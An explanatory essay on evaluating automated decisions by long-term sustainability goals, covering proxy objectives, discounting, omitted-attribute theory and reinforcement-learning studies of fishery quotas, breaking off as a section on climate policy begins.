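# Judging automated decisions by long-term environmental and social goals

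## How a long-term goal becomes something a machine can pursue

Computer systems now make or shape many decisions whose effects last for decades. They propose how many fish a fleet should take, choose when a data centre draws electricity, sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work, and help agencies draft environmental reviews of roads and pipelines. Some learned by trial and error, while others apply a formula that a statistician fitted once. Each pursues a quantity that can be measured fairly soon, but the people it serves also care about outcomes that appear only much later.

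Judging an automated decision by a long-term goal requires a clearly defined goal and knowledge of whether, and in what form, the system received it. The long-term goal that governments and companies name most often is sustainability, and its usual definition leaves many details for a programmer to fill in.

### What sustainability asks for

The definition of sustainable development comes from *Our Common Future*, a 1987 United Nations report by a commission chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Development is sustainable if it meets the needs of people alive now "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". By needs, the commission meant above all the essential needs of the world's poor, which it said should take priority over everything else. It also recognised that technology and social organisation limit what the environment can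 supply. The commission held that concern for fairness between generations must logically extend to fairness within each generation.

The Brundtland report offers practical guidance beyond its famous definition of sustainable development. Forests and fish stocks need not shrink as long as people take no more than grows back. But the commission warned that whoever sets a maximum sustainable yield (the most people can take from a renewable resource in each period without running it down) must account for effects on the whole ecosystem. For oil and minerals, which do not grow back, the rate of use should close off as few future options as possible. This advice is sensible, but turning it into a number would take more work.

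*The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, by Owe and Baum, lists what anyone who uses the term "sustainability" has to settle: what people should be able to sustain and why, for how long, and with how much effort compared with other aims. The Brundtland definition is about human needs, so it gives little protection to a species whose extinction would hardly affect people. "Future generations" implies decades at least, but sustaining the next few generations can require very different measures from sustaining all later ones. Of the 82 publications on AI and sustainability that Owe and Baum reviewed, none stated how much effort sustainability deserves, and 74 gave no time scale, so a developer will rarely find a date to plan towards in them.

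They add that sustainability is a minimum standard. A society that stayed at bare subsistence for ever could satisfy the Brundtland definition, but few people would call it a success.

Most later writing divides sustainability into environmental, social and economic parts, the "three pillars". Purvis, Mao and Robinson (2019), in *Three pillars of sustainability*, found no single origin for the scheme, which emerged gradually from social and ecological criticism of mainstream economics. That history may be why it doesn't rank the pillars. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023), in *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal*, ask what happens if the pillars count equally but conflict, for example whether a government may weigh the loss of a natural system against a fall in poverty. They imagine an AI system for protecting biodiversity that recommends removing people from settlements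 where they have lived for generations. This would advance the environmental goal but harm the social one, and a more accurate model of the ecosystem would not settle which matters more. The pillars conflict because they draw on the same land, money and time, and because the gains and losses fall on different people. The Brundtland commission also recognized that solutions which leave everyone better off are rare.

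"Sustainable AI" can mean AI systems that are built and run without using too much electricity, water and hardware, or AI systems whose decisions are good for the environment and society over time. *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) sets out 19 criteria and 67 indicators that deal mainly with how organisations develop and operate AI, but it also notes that the same technology can predict the energy use of buildings and speed up the search for oil and gas. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) separates AI's direct use of resources from the harm that arises once it is part of farming, oil extraction or waste handling. The amount of power a program uses doesn't determine whether its decisions will empty a fishery or save it. The two meanings overlap only where the decision concerns AI's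 own electricity use, as when software schedules a data centre's work.

### Turning the goal into a number

Every automated decision system has an objective, the quantity its builders design or instruct it to increase or reduce. For example, a planning program might be told to raise the harvest in a district with ten units of land, each of which can grow crops or remain wetland. The harvest is the objective. If the district wants prosperity, the harvest is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. The wetland, which holds back floods and filters the water, is an omitted goal, something people value that is not in the objective.

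A proxy can fail even when the goal behind it is right. *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Garber and colleagues, 2025) collects measures for software that suggests products, films or news to people. One of them averages the estimated carbon footprint of all recommended items across items and users. Total emissions can rise even while this average falls, if the recommendations lead people to buy more. The measure also needs data that shops often lack, so the paper defines label coverage, the share of items whose sustainability status is known. If coverage is 20%, a good footprint score leaves out the other 80% of the shop's items.

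Rewarding intermediate steps is another source of trouble, and it is tempting with long-term goals because the final result takes so long to arrive. Suppose a reforestation program earns a large reward for a mature forest and a very small one for each season it spends planting seedlings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an abstract decision problem roughly like this, in which reaching the end brings a large reward followed by a very long stretch without any. A system that maximises its average reward then does best by staying at the intermediate step forever, so even a small reward for that step can keep the system from reaching the goal.

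The horizon is how far ahead a system, or an evaluation of it, counts consequences. Felfernig and colleagues measure "long-term" customer satisfaction by averaging a user's scores over a chosen number of periods. Their example uses twelve months, which is much longer than a click takes but very short compared with the life of a forest.

Many systems have no sharp cut-off and let the future fade instead. This is standard in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the system maximises

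$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of an effect once for each step into the future. Economists usually quote the discount rate $\rho$, the yearly rate at which future effects lose weight. The yearly discount factor is $1/(1+\rho)$, so a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.3%.

Even a discount factor close to 1 shrinks distant harms quickly. With a factor of 0.95 a year, a harm ten years away keeps 60% of its weight and a harm 25 years away keeps 28%. At fifty years the weight is $0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$, or about 8%, so the harm must be thirteen times as large as a harm today to count equally. At a hundred years the weight is 0.6%. The weight also depends on how long each step is. If the system takes one step a day with a factor of 0.99 per step, an effect one year away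 keeps less than 3% of its weight.

Climate economists have long disputed whether harm to people not yet born should be discounted at all. When managing a harvested animal population, the discount factor $\gamma$ can determine whether leaving animals to breed is worth more than harvesting them now. Engineers often choose a lower $\gamma$ because it makes training run more smoothly, but whatever the reason, a lower value gives long-term outcomes less weight.

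### What becomes of a goal that nobody wrote in

In the district, let $y$ be the land under crops and $w$ the wetland, with $y + w = 10$. Suppose the true value to the people who live there is $\ln(y) + \ln(w)$, so the first few units of either matter a great deal and further units matter less. The program's objective contains only $y$. The program begins with two units of crops and converts wetland step by step.

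| Crops $y$ (the objective) | Wetland $w$ | True value $\ln(y) + \ln(w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |

The program helps at first. The district had too few fields, so each conversion adds more value than it removes until the land is evenly split. An evaluation at that point would have approved the system, even if it measured true value perfectly. An evaluator who only checks whether people are better off than at the start would keep approving it until eight units are under crops, although value has been falling since five. By (9, 1), people are much worse off than at the start, but the objective is at its highest figure yet.

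This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The idea goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart. Several mechanisms can produce this effect. In the district, the harvest tracked true value over the range where someone might first have checked it, but stopped tracking it beyond that range.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that something like this happens in a wide class of cases. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are scarce, so only states $s$ that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once all resources are in use, more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine's objective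 includes only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and rises with each of those. Nobody ever changes the objective, and the machine keeps increasing it as far as possible.

If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged.

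Ending at the floor may be harmless if the floor is high enough. For any chosen level of utility, however low, the main theorem gives two conditions under which the machine will eventually push the person below it, whichever attributes the objective mentions and whatever optimisation method the machine uses. First, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below the chosen level. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that where compactness fails, one can construct an incomplete objective and a path for the machine along which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

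Familiar economic assumptions are enough to produce compactness. It holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, if each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources, tending to zero, and if the resources needed for a further unit never shrink towards zero. The paper's example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the objective includes only the first two, true utility rises, levels off and then drops, and the same happens with any other pair. These results are calculated from the model, not measured on a platform.

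The outcome for the district depends heavily on the floor on wetland. If a law protects three units of wetland, the program stops at (7, 3), where value is 3.04, which is below the best possible but above the start. The program leaves people worse off than at the start only if it can go below two units.

The model also unrealistically assumes that systems optimise for ever and that people never revise their objectives. It leaves out attributes that support each other. If the wetland watered the fields, a program that maximised the harvest would keep some wetland, but only if the lost water reduced the harvest within the program's horizon and the loss still carried enough weight after discounting. This protection is therefore weakest for the slow effects that matter here. The theorem is best read as a statement about direction: when resources are scarce, continued optimisation of the attributes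 in an objective takes resources from those it omits.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the machine to change any attribute omitted from its objective. Every gain in the objective is then a true gain, because nothing else has changed. But the omitted attributes are numerous and mostly unknown, and a designer who could list them all would probably not have omitted them. The rule can also be too strict. All the land in the district is in use, so a program that may not change the wetland can do nothing, and the real improvement from (2, 8) to (5, 5) never happens.

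They also consider a person who looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then changes the objective or switches the machine off. In the worst case this achieves nothing either. A machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a minute gain in the objective, and against such a machine the only safe move is to switch it off at once. So they add an assumption, that the machine is efficient and sacrifices omitted attributes only where this really serves the objective. They then define the sensitivity of an attribute as

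$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the utility of a little more of it relative to the resources it takes. If the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the moment, improving it raises true utility, at least for small changes. The person then checks again and picks a new set.

In the district, the sensitivities are $1/y$ for crops and $1/w$ for wetland. At the start they are 0.5 and 0.125, so a crop objective is the right one. At (5, 5) they are equal, and the person should stop the program. A later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), lists the theorem among works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises to protect against badly specified objectives.

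Choosing the objective afresh at each check requires a machine that changes the world slowly compared with the intervals between checks and does not obstruct the person who changes its objective. That person must also be able to see the true state, including the omitted attributes, which is probably the hardest requirement for long-term goals. If draining a wetland leads to floods twenty years later, an inspector who looks at this year's damage will find nothing wrong at (9, 1). In the model, combining this method with holding the omitted attributes fixed between checks leads to the best possible state. But the combination needs the assumptions of both methods, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that each is difficult to put into practice alone.

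### Four ways of writing the goal in

The more direct response is to build the long-term goal into the system from the start. Let $x$ be a decision, $f(x)$ the quantity the system already pursues, and $g(x)$ a measure of the long-term goal. Everything below assumes that such a measure exists, though it has all the weaknesses of a proxy.

**A weighted sum.** The system maximises

$$f(x) + \lambda\, g(x),$$

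where the weight $\lambda$ states how much of $f$ one unit of $g$ is worth. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, arrive at a formula of this type by way of what economists call externalities, costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision. Their example is a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting and so loses the conversations that used to happen there. They add harm to outsiders to the cost that the system minimises, subtract benefits to outsiders, give each a weight, and let the people affected help to adjust the weights later.

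The weakness of this approach is the weight, which sets a fixed rate of exchange between things that have no market price. Small errors in it can have large effects. If the district's program maximises $y + \lambda w$, the whole district becomes fields when the weight is below 1 and wetland when it is above 1. No weight makes an even split the single best choice. Using logarithms in the formula would fix this, but to choose them somebody must already know how the value of a wetland changes as it shrinks. Discounting can also offset a large weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a harm with a weight of ten that occurs in fifty years counts for less than one unit of harm today.

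**A hard constraint.** This is a limit that the system may not cross, however much the objective would gain:

$$\text{maximise } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \ge c.$$

A constraint doesn't require anyone to decide how much $g$ is worth relative to other goals. In the district, a limit of $w \ge 5$ gives the best outcome, and a limit of 3 at least prevents the worst. Nokhiz and colleagues combine the two methods by weighting harms and capping the total use of resources. The main weakness of a constraint is that the system places no value on $g$ above the limit, so in any real conflict it lets $g$ fall to the limit. The goal then depends entirely on the number $c$. The system has no reason to leave a margin, so if the survey overstates the wetland by one unit, the district ends up one unit short.

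**Staying inside a safe region.** A constraint on today's decision may come too late for a system that has its own momentum. Suppose that a wetland smaller than four units dries out without further help. A program with a limit of three can then obey the limit this year and still doom the wetland. The alternative is to describe a region $S$ of acceptable states of the world and to demand that the state stays in it at every step up to the horizon $T$:

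$$s_t \in S \quad \text{for all } t = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

To keep conditions within a safe region, the system has to look ahead and avoid states that are fine today but from which it could no longer prevent a later exit. The weakness is that someone has to know where the region's limits are and how conditions change near them, and for natural thresholds people often learn this by crossing them. Staying within the region also doesn't mean conditions are good, since a poor but stable district may be safe.

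In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) used a stylised model to compare three rules for managing a tipping element, a system that can shift into a different state once pressure on it grows too high. The rules were to maximise economic welfare, act sustainably, or stay within a safe operating space. Following one rule did not guarantee meeting the requirements of another. The researchers suggest that climate, fisheries and farming may lie in the range where the economic optimum is neither sustainable nor safe. The model is too simple to establish this for any actual fishery, but it does show that good optimisation cannot be assumed to deliver safety.

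**A list of best trade-offs.** The system can also leave the goals separate and treat the objective as a list of quantities,

$$\text{maximise } \big(f(x),\, g(x)\big).$$

There is usually no single best answer, so the system discards every option that another option beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. People then choose from the remaining options, called the Pareto frontier after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Felfernig and colleagues frame the problem of a greener recommender this way, with accuracy and sustainability as the two goals. This approach is attractive because it keeps the value judgement visible. For example, a council can see how much harvest it would give up for each additional unit of wetland before it decides.

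The frontier may rule out very little, though. In the district, it eliminates only options that leave land idle, so (2, 8), (5, 5) and (9, 1) all remain. With six or seven goals, the list of remaining options becomes hard for anyone to read, and like any other objective, it leaves out goals that nobody measured. Some of the people who will live with the choice are also not born yet, so they can't take part in making it.

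## Fishing quotas learned from simulated fish stocks

Fisheries make a good first case because the goal of catching fish without running the stock down is fairly easy to express in numbers. Economists and ecologists also worked out the best quotas for simple fisheries long before anyone applied machine learning to them. Researchers can therefore compare a learned quota with a known right answer, which is possible for few environmental problems.

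### How much a stock can yield

The simplest standard model is logistic growth. Let $x$ be the size of the stock in tonnes. The carrying capacity $K$ is the size at which an unfished stock stops growing, and the growth rate $r$ is the yearly rate at which a very small stock increases. Each year the stock adds

$$G(x) = r x \left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

tonnes. Take $r = 0.3$ and $K = 1{,}000$. A stock of 100 tonnes adds 27 tonnes a year, because there are few fish to breed. A stock of 900 tonnes also adds 27, because food and space run short. Growth peaks halfway, at 500 tonnes, where the stock adds 75. This is the maximum sustainable yield. In general it equals $rK/4$, at a stock of $K/2$.

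A fixed quota of 75 tonnes would still be dangerous. If a survey puts the stock at 500 tonnes when it is really 400, the stock grows by 72 tonnes but the fleet takes 75, so the stock shrinks. Below 500 tonnes, a smaller stock grows less, so the gap between catch and growth widens every year until there are no fish left.

Rules that respond to the stock are safer. Under constant escapement, the fleet takes everything above a target stock and nothing below it. Under constant mortality, it takes the same share every year, 15% in this example. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) points out that constant escapement can close a fishery for several years in a row, while constant mortality depends heavily on a good estimate of $r$. Most US fisheries use some version of constant mortality, and managers typically set the catch rate at a fraction, such as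 80%, of the highest rate that is sustainable in their model.

### What discounting does to the best stock

Under maximum sustainable yield, a fish caught in a hundred years counts as much as one caught today, whereas a business usually values the earlier catch more. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that fishing a species to extinction may be the most profitable choice for its owner, even without rival fleets.

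The result takes only a few lines if fishing costs nothing and the price of fish is fixed. Suppose the owner leaves one more tonne in the water this year. That costs one tonne of catch now. Next year the tonne is still there, along with the extra growth it made possible, which is $G'(x)$, the slope of the growth curve. With a yearly discount rate $\rho$, waiting pays as long as

$$\frac{1 + G'(x)}{1 + \rho} > 1, \quad \text{that is, as long as } G'(x) > \rho.$$

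The best stock is the one at which the two sides are equal. For logistic growth $G'(x) = r(1 - 2x/K)$, so

$$x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{r}\right).$$

If the discount rate is as high as the growth rate, the best stock is zero. The table gives the best stock for the fish in the example and for a slow-growing species with $r = 0.05$ and the same capacity.

| Yearly discount rate | Best stock, $r = 0.3$ | Yearly catch at that stock | Best stock, $r = 0.05$ |
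|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 75 | 500 |
| 1% | 483 | 74.9 | 400 |
| 5% | 417 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 333 | 66.7 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a discount rate of 30%, a catch of 75 tonnes a year for ever is worth 75/0.3 = 250 tonnes today. The owner gains more by selling all 500 tonnes at once.

Programmers who choose a discount factor $\gamma$ to make training easier also affect how many fish the program leaves in the water. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues note that the factor leads the program to look for rewards within about $1/\ln(1/\gamma)$ steps. That is about 100 steps for a factor of 0.99 and 20 for a factor of 0.95, both of which look like ordinary values. With one step a year, the best plan for the slow-growing species keeps about 400 tonnes of fish at 0.99 and none at 0.95. With monthly steps, even a factor of 0.99 amounts to a discount rate of almost 13% a year, which makes extinction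 the best plan for any species that grows more slowly than that.

A well-known reply to Clark's result is that fish become harder to find as they become scarce, so the last tonnes cost a lot to catch and a profit-maximising owner will leave them alone. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, studied four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy, and found that discounted profit was highest with a larger stock than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes Hilborn as saying this works only where fishers hold shares of the catch and don't have to race each other for it. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when benefits aren't proportional to the catch, a high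 interest rate makes extinction the best plan only if the stock is small to begin with, so depleted stocks are still at risk.

This reply holds only if the objective includes the cost of fishing. If the reward is tonnes of fish caught, as in much of the research on learned quotas, the last fish counts as no more expensive to catch than the first, and the formula above applies fully.

A fixed end date can do similar damage even when the objective includes costs. *Optimal Control of Fluid Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) tests a machine-learning method on simulated fisheries. The objective is profit up to a final date, and fish left after that date have no value. Close to the date, leaving fish to breed earns nothing, so it is profitable to fish any stock large enough to cover the cost of fishing. With values from the middle of the paper's parameter ranges, this includes any stock above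 about a fifth of capacity.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a benchmark with the extreme case of a fleet that ignores the future. The simulation caps the fleet's catch at one and a half times the maximum sustainable yield, so the stock loses at least half that yield every period. Even a stock at full capacity would be gone within 20 periods.

### A quota rule learned by trial and error

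Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained a program to set quotas for a single simulated stock. Each simulated year, the program receives the size of the stock (the state) and sets a quota (the action). The simulation then removes the catch, gives the program a reward equal to the amount caught, and calculates next year's stock from a growth equation with random good and bad years. The program is trained to maximize the discounted total of these rewards.

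The program is not given the growth equation. Its decision rule is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which turns a stock size into a quota. As the program tries out quotas, an algorithm called TD3 adjusts those numbers so that choices with a large total reward become more likely. Such training can take thousands to millions of simulated steps. The researchers then stop adjusting the numbers and test the network in new runs.

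Mathematicians have already proved that constant escapement is the best possible rule for this fishery. The learned rule was similar. Like constant escapement, it stopped all fishing below the target stock, and its total reward over 100 test runs was indistinguishable from the optimum. But it set slightly lower quotas, especially for large stocks, which left more fish in the water. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues attribute this to the simulations, where very large stocks were rare, so the program was trained on few of them.

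This small excess of caution is welcome but unintended, and a different training run might err towards overfishing. Two rules can leave quite different amounts of fish in the sea and earn nearly the same reward. In the example above, a stock of 417 tonnes yields only 3% less a year than a stock of 500. An evaluator therefore has to check the stock as well as the reward.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also compared the learned rule with the history of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The stock fell steeply over those years, while catches fell only slowly. The learned rule would have set much lower quotas in most years and eventually closed the fishery. The researchers acknowledge that they can't know whether the hake would have recovered. The comparison provides little evidence about machine learning itself, because constant escapement would also have closed the fishery once the stock fell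 below its target.

Their other example has no known best answer. An ecosystem is in a good state, but its environment is slowly getting worse. An environmental parameter starts at 0.19, and if it passes about 0.215, the ecosystem tips into a poor state. To bring the ecosystem back, a manager has to push the parameter down to 0.165. The reward is the benefit people get from the ecosystem minus the cost of conservation, which rises with the square of the effort. The researchers compared the learned rule with a fixed effort that exactly cancels the yearly decline.

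The fixed effort kept the ecosystem close to the threshold, and in most runs random shocks eventually pushed it across. The learned rule did much better. It gave up a lot of reward at first to move the ecosystem a little further from the threshold, and by about the 200th step it was ahead on reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward 200 steps away would keep less than one twenty-thousandth of its weight, so a program with that setting might never have learned to give up the early reward.

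In 3 of the 100 runs, the ecosystem declined so far that the learned rule stopped spending on it. That may well be the right decision given the costs and benefits in the reward function. But it makes the decision of when to abandon the ecosystem depend on two numbers in that function, the value of the ecosystem and the cost of effort.

### Several species and a penalty for collapse

Real managers fish in waters with many species, and here the classical rules lose their guarantee of being optimal. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues built four simulations of increasing difficulty to see whether a learned rule would do better:

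- Model 1 has one species with a tipping point.
- Model 2 has two competing species and a predator that eats both, and the fleet catches one of the competitors.
- Model 3 is the same, but the fleet catches both competitors.
- Model 4 adds a rough imitation of climate change, in which the growth rate of one fished species halves over 100 years.

Each run lasted up to 200 simulated years. The baselines were constant escapement and constant mortality, and the researchers chose the best version of each by searching a grid of possible values. A different training algorithm, PPO, took at most about an hour to train each model on two commercial graphics processors.

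In Model 1 the program rediscovered constant escapement, and in Model 2 all the rules performed about equally well. But when the fleet caught two species, the learned rule earned more than either classical rule and its runs rarely ended in a collapse, while the classical rules often led to early collapses. Constant mortality also beat constant escapement by a wide margin, although constant escapement is the better rule for a single species. Taking only 80% or 90% of the best share made constant mortality safer but reduced the catch considerably.

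Most of the collapses were of the predator. Nobody fishes for it, and if anything the fleet gains when it disappears, because there are more fish left to catch. A reward for catch alone would therefore leave out the predator's survival as a goal. To prevent this, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues added a penalty. If any of the three species falls below 0.05, a drop of about 90 to 95% from its natural level, the run ends and the program loses $100/t$ points, where $t$ is the year. The learned rule reduced fishing on both prey species when predators became scarce, which a rule that treats each fished species separately can't do.

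The penalty for a collapse is 100 points in year 1 but only one point in year 100. A single species with the same growth rate and capacity, living alone, could yield at most 0.25 points a year. The program also loses all the catches it would have made in the remaining years, which is a strong incentive to prevent a collapse early on but a weak one near year 200. The objective therefore gives the program far more reason to protect the predator at the start of the run than at the end, much as discounting would.

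In some cases, the rule learned in Model 1 called for heavy fishing on a nearly extinct stock. According to the researchers, this is probably because the program encountered stocks early in training that were about to collapse anyway, so taking the last fish brought a higher reward, and it later encountered such stocks too rarely to unlearn the behavior. This would worry a fisheries manager because a bad quota does the most harm when a stock is nearly extinct, which is also where the program has the least experience.

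The learned rule kept its advantage when Montealegre-Mora and colleagues changed the model's parameters at random. But they trained a new program for each set of parameters and compared it only with constant escapement, the weaker baseline in these models. The check shows that the method works for many simulated fisheries, but not how well a program trained on one fishery would manage another, as it would have to if the simulation were slightly wrong. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, warn that rules learned in a single simulation rarely work after even small changes, and can depend on trivial details such as the units of measurement. The four models also assume that managers know the size of every stock exactly and that fleets take exactly what the rule prescribes.

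### The same lake under three objectives

A later study, *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumption of perfect surveys. It simulates walleye, a popular sport fish, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. About 30 of these lakes have a special licence system that lets managers cap the catch. Walleye are hard to manage because they occasionally produce far more young than usual. In the simulation, each year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish.

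The model follows 20 age classes for 1,000 years. A manager sees only the result of a survey, with a typical error of 10%. The study compares five rules:

- a constant share of the stock each year,
- the Canadian government's default precautionary rule, which stops fishing below one threshold and raises it gradually up to another,
- the same type of rule with the thresholds and top fishing rate chosen by a computer search,
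- a neural network that sees the total weight of the surveyed fish,
- a larger neural network that also sees their average weight.

The researchers optimised these rules for three objectives. The first is the total catch. The second raises each year's catch to the power of 0.6 before adding up the years, so a steady catch scores better than a few very large ones. The third counts only fish older than ten years, the large ones that trophy anglers want. The scores below are averages over 500 test runs and are comparable only within a column.

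| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canadian default | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Default type, optimised | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Machine learning had no advantage over a well-tuned simple rule in total catch. Most of the differences in that column are also small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 24). The rules behind these similar scores are surprisingly different. The best constant-share rule takes 13% of the fish each year. The optimised precautionary rule takes up to 63% when fish are plentiful and nothing when they are scarce, for about 7% more catch in total. Anyone who fishes these lakes would notice the difference, but it has little effect on the objective. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues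 conclude that managers have considerable freedom to pursue other goals even where the law requires them to maximise yield.

When the objective rewarded a steady catch, the optimised rules all moved towards a constant share of about 12 or 13%.

The trophy objective produced a very different rule. The network that received average weight as an input learned to stop fishing after a bumper year, wait until most of the fish from that year were large, and then take about three quarters of the fish open to harvest in a short burst. It scored about 30% higher than any other rule. Nobody had programmed this strategy, although the ecologist Carl Walters had shown in 1969 that pulses of fishing can be optimal when fishers can't avoid killing fish of all ages. Anglers who want bigger fish may not want this pattern, because it would give them some spectacular seasons and many with no fishing.

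A precautionary rule with both thresholds close to zero is practically the same as a constant share, so the optimised version should score at least 96 in the last column, but it scored 89. The computer search probably missed the best settings, and the same could be true of the networks, which is a reason for some caution about all of these numbers.

### How fisheries already compare rules

Fisheries scientists tested quota rules in simulations before they had reinforcement learning. In management strategy evaluation, analysts write a handful of candidate rules, simulate the fishery under each, and compare the results against several explicit objectives. Fishers, conservation groups and other interested people usually help choose those objectives.

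Lapeyrolerie and colleagues call this "closely analogous" to reinforcement learning, except that the program generates and tests a very large number of rules on its own. This helps because analysts can't test a rule that nobody has thought of, and they usually consider only rules based on the total weight of the stock, sometimes because legislation requires it. They would probably have missed the trophy-fishing rule, for example.

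The two methods handle values differently, however. Management strategy evaluation can keep the objectives separate, so a group can see that one rule gives more fish and another gives fewer closed seasons, and then debate which to choose. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward before training starts, so somebody has to decide beforehand how to weigh the objectives. The walleye study avoids part of this problem by training separately for each objective, but it scores each rule only on the objective it was trained for. A lake manager would also want to know, for example, how steady the catch is under the trophy rule.

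A sensible compromise would be to include the learned rule as one more candidate in an ordinary management strategy evaluation. Analysts could then score it on every objective people care about and test it in simulations that differ from the one it was trained in. This would catch some of the weaknesses described above, including strange quotas for nearly extinct stocks if a few runs start with such stocks.

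No fishery appears to set its quotas with a learned rule yet. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, described such uses as mainly "proposed, rather than implemented". In July 2025, the walleye study still presented the method as a research tool, while Alberta's managers set their limits from indicators measured in autumn net surveys. Interest is growing, and researchers are also trying to learn quota rules from past records without a simulator.

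### Who defines the fishery, and who answers for a collapse

Chapman and colleagues argue that the people who set up a learning problem hold power over the outcome, even if elected officials approve the final quota. They distinguish three kinds of power, following the political theorist Steven Lukes. Whoever writes the reward decides whose interests count. Whoever limits what a reward or simulation may look like controls the agenda. Whoever chooses the states and actions has what they call "world-making" power, because those choices shape what everybody else takes for granted about the fishery.

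The paper's example is a program that sets the quota for one fish stock. If the state it uses includes only the size of that stock, it can't respond to anything else in the sea. If its only possible action is setting an annual quota, it can't recommend closing a spawning ground for two months. Both design choices affect who gains and who loses, though neither looks political.

In the walleye study, changing the objective turned a steady fishery into one with long closures, for the same lake and fish. In the three-species models, the predator was protected by a penalty that a few researchers chose, and the paper calls its collapse threshold a "rule of thumb".

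This problem may not be specific to reinforcement learning. Chapman and colleagues concede that human-made rules can raise similar problems with different people in charge, and that those who already hold power have always defined environmental problems. Their 2023 paper provides some evidence for this. In Delaware Bay, on the US east coast, migratory shorebirds declined steeply after horseshoe crab harvests increased in the 1990s, and the fisheries commission started to regulate the harvest only after that decline. People had left the birds out of their decisions without using an algorithm. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting limits with a formal cycle of models and monitoring since 1995, but its population model leaves out climate change, and this omission is starting to limit the model's usefulness.

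The choice of states, actions and rewards is therefore an old problem, and it would be unfair to criticize only machine learning for it. Two parts of the argument apply more specifically to machine learning, and one is opacity. A constant-escapement rule is a single number that fishers can dispute at a public meeting, whereas a neural network has thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually. How much this matters depends on the number of inputs. With one or two, anyone can plot the whole rule and read off the quota for every possible stock, as these studies do. With three species, the plots show only slices of the rule, and with dozens of inputs they would be of little help.

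Government agencies generally run today's environmental models, but Chapman and colleagues expect technology companies to become involved because reinforcement learning requires skill and computing power. The companies' software may be proprietary, and their interests may differ from the public's. This is plausible for large systems, though university researchers developed the programs in these studies, trained them in an hour or two, and published their code.

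Chapman and colleagues also ask who would be responsible if a stock collapsed under a learned rule. A negligence claim generally requires that the harm was foreseeable. A developer could argue that the rule emerged from training and that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Chapman and colleagues worry that this defence might succeed and leave nobody liable.

The defence seems weaker where developers have tested their rule properly. A team that runs 100 simulations and sees three collapses has foreseen that a collapse is possible. An agency could require developers to publish that figure before it adopts a rule. This would fit the remedies Chapman and colleagues propose: involving the affected communities in defining the problem, keeping the data and code open, and settling legal responsibility in advance. They also want developers to document how they tuned and trained the program.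 For a slow-growing species, the discount factor may be the most important detail to document.

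## Climate policy chosen with models of the economy and the Earth

Climate policy resembles fishing in that people use up something that recovers slowly, and what they do today limits what they can do later. But the delays are much longer, and nobody knows the best policy in advance. Several groups have applied reinforcement learning to the problem in simulations that combine an economy with a climate.

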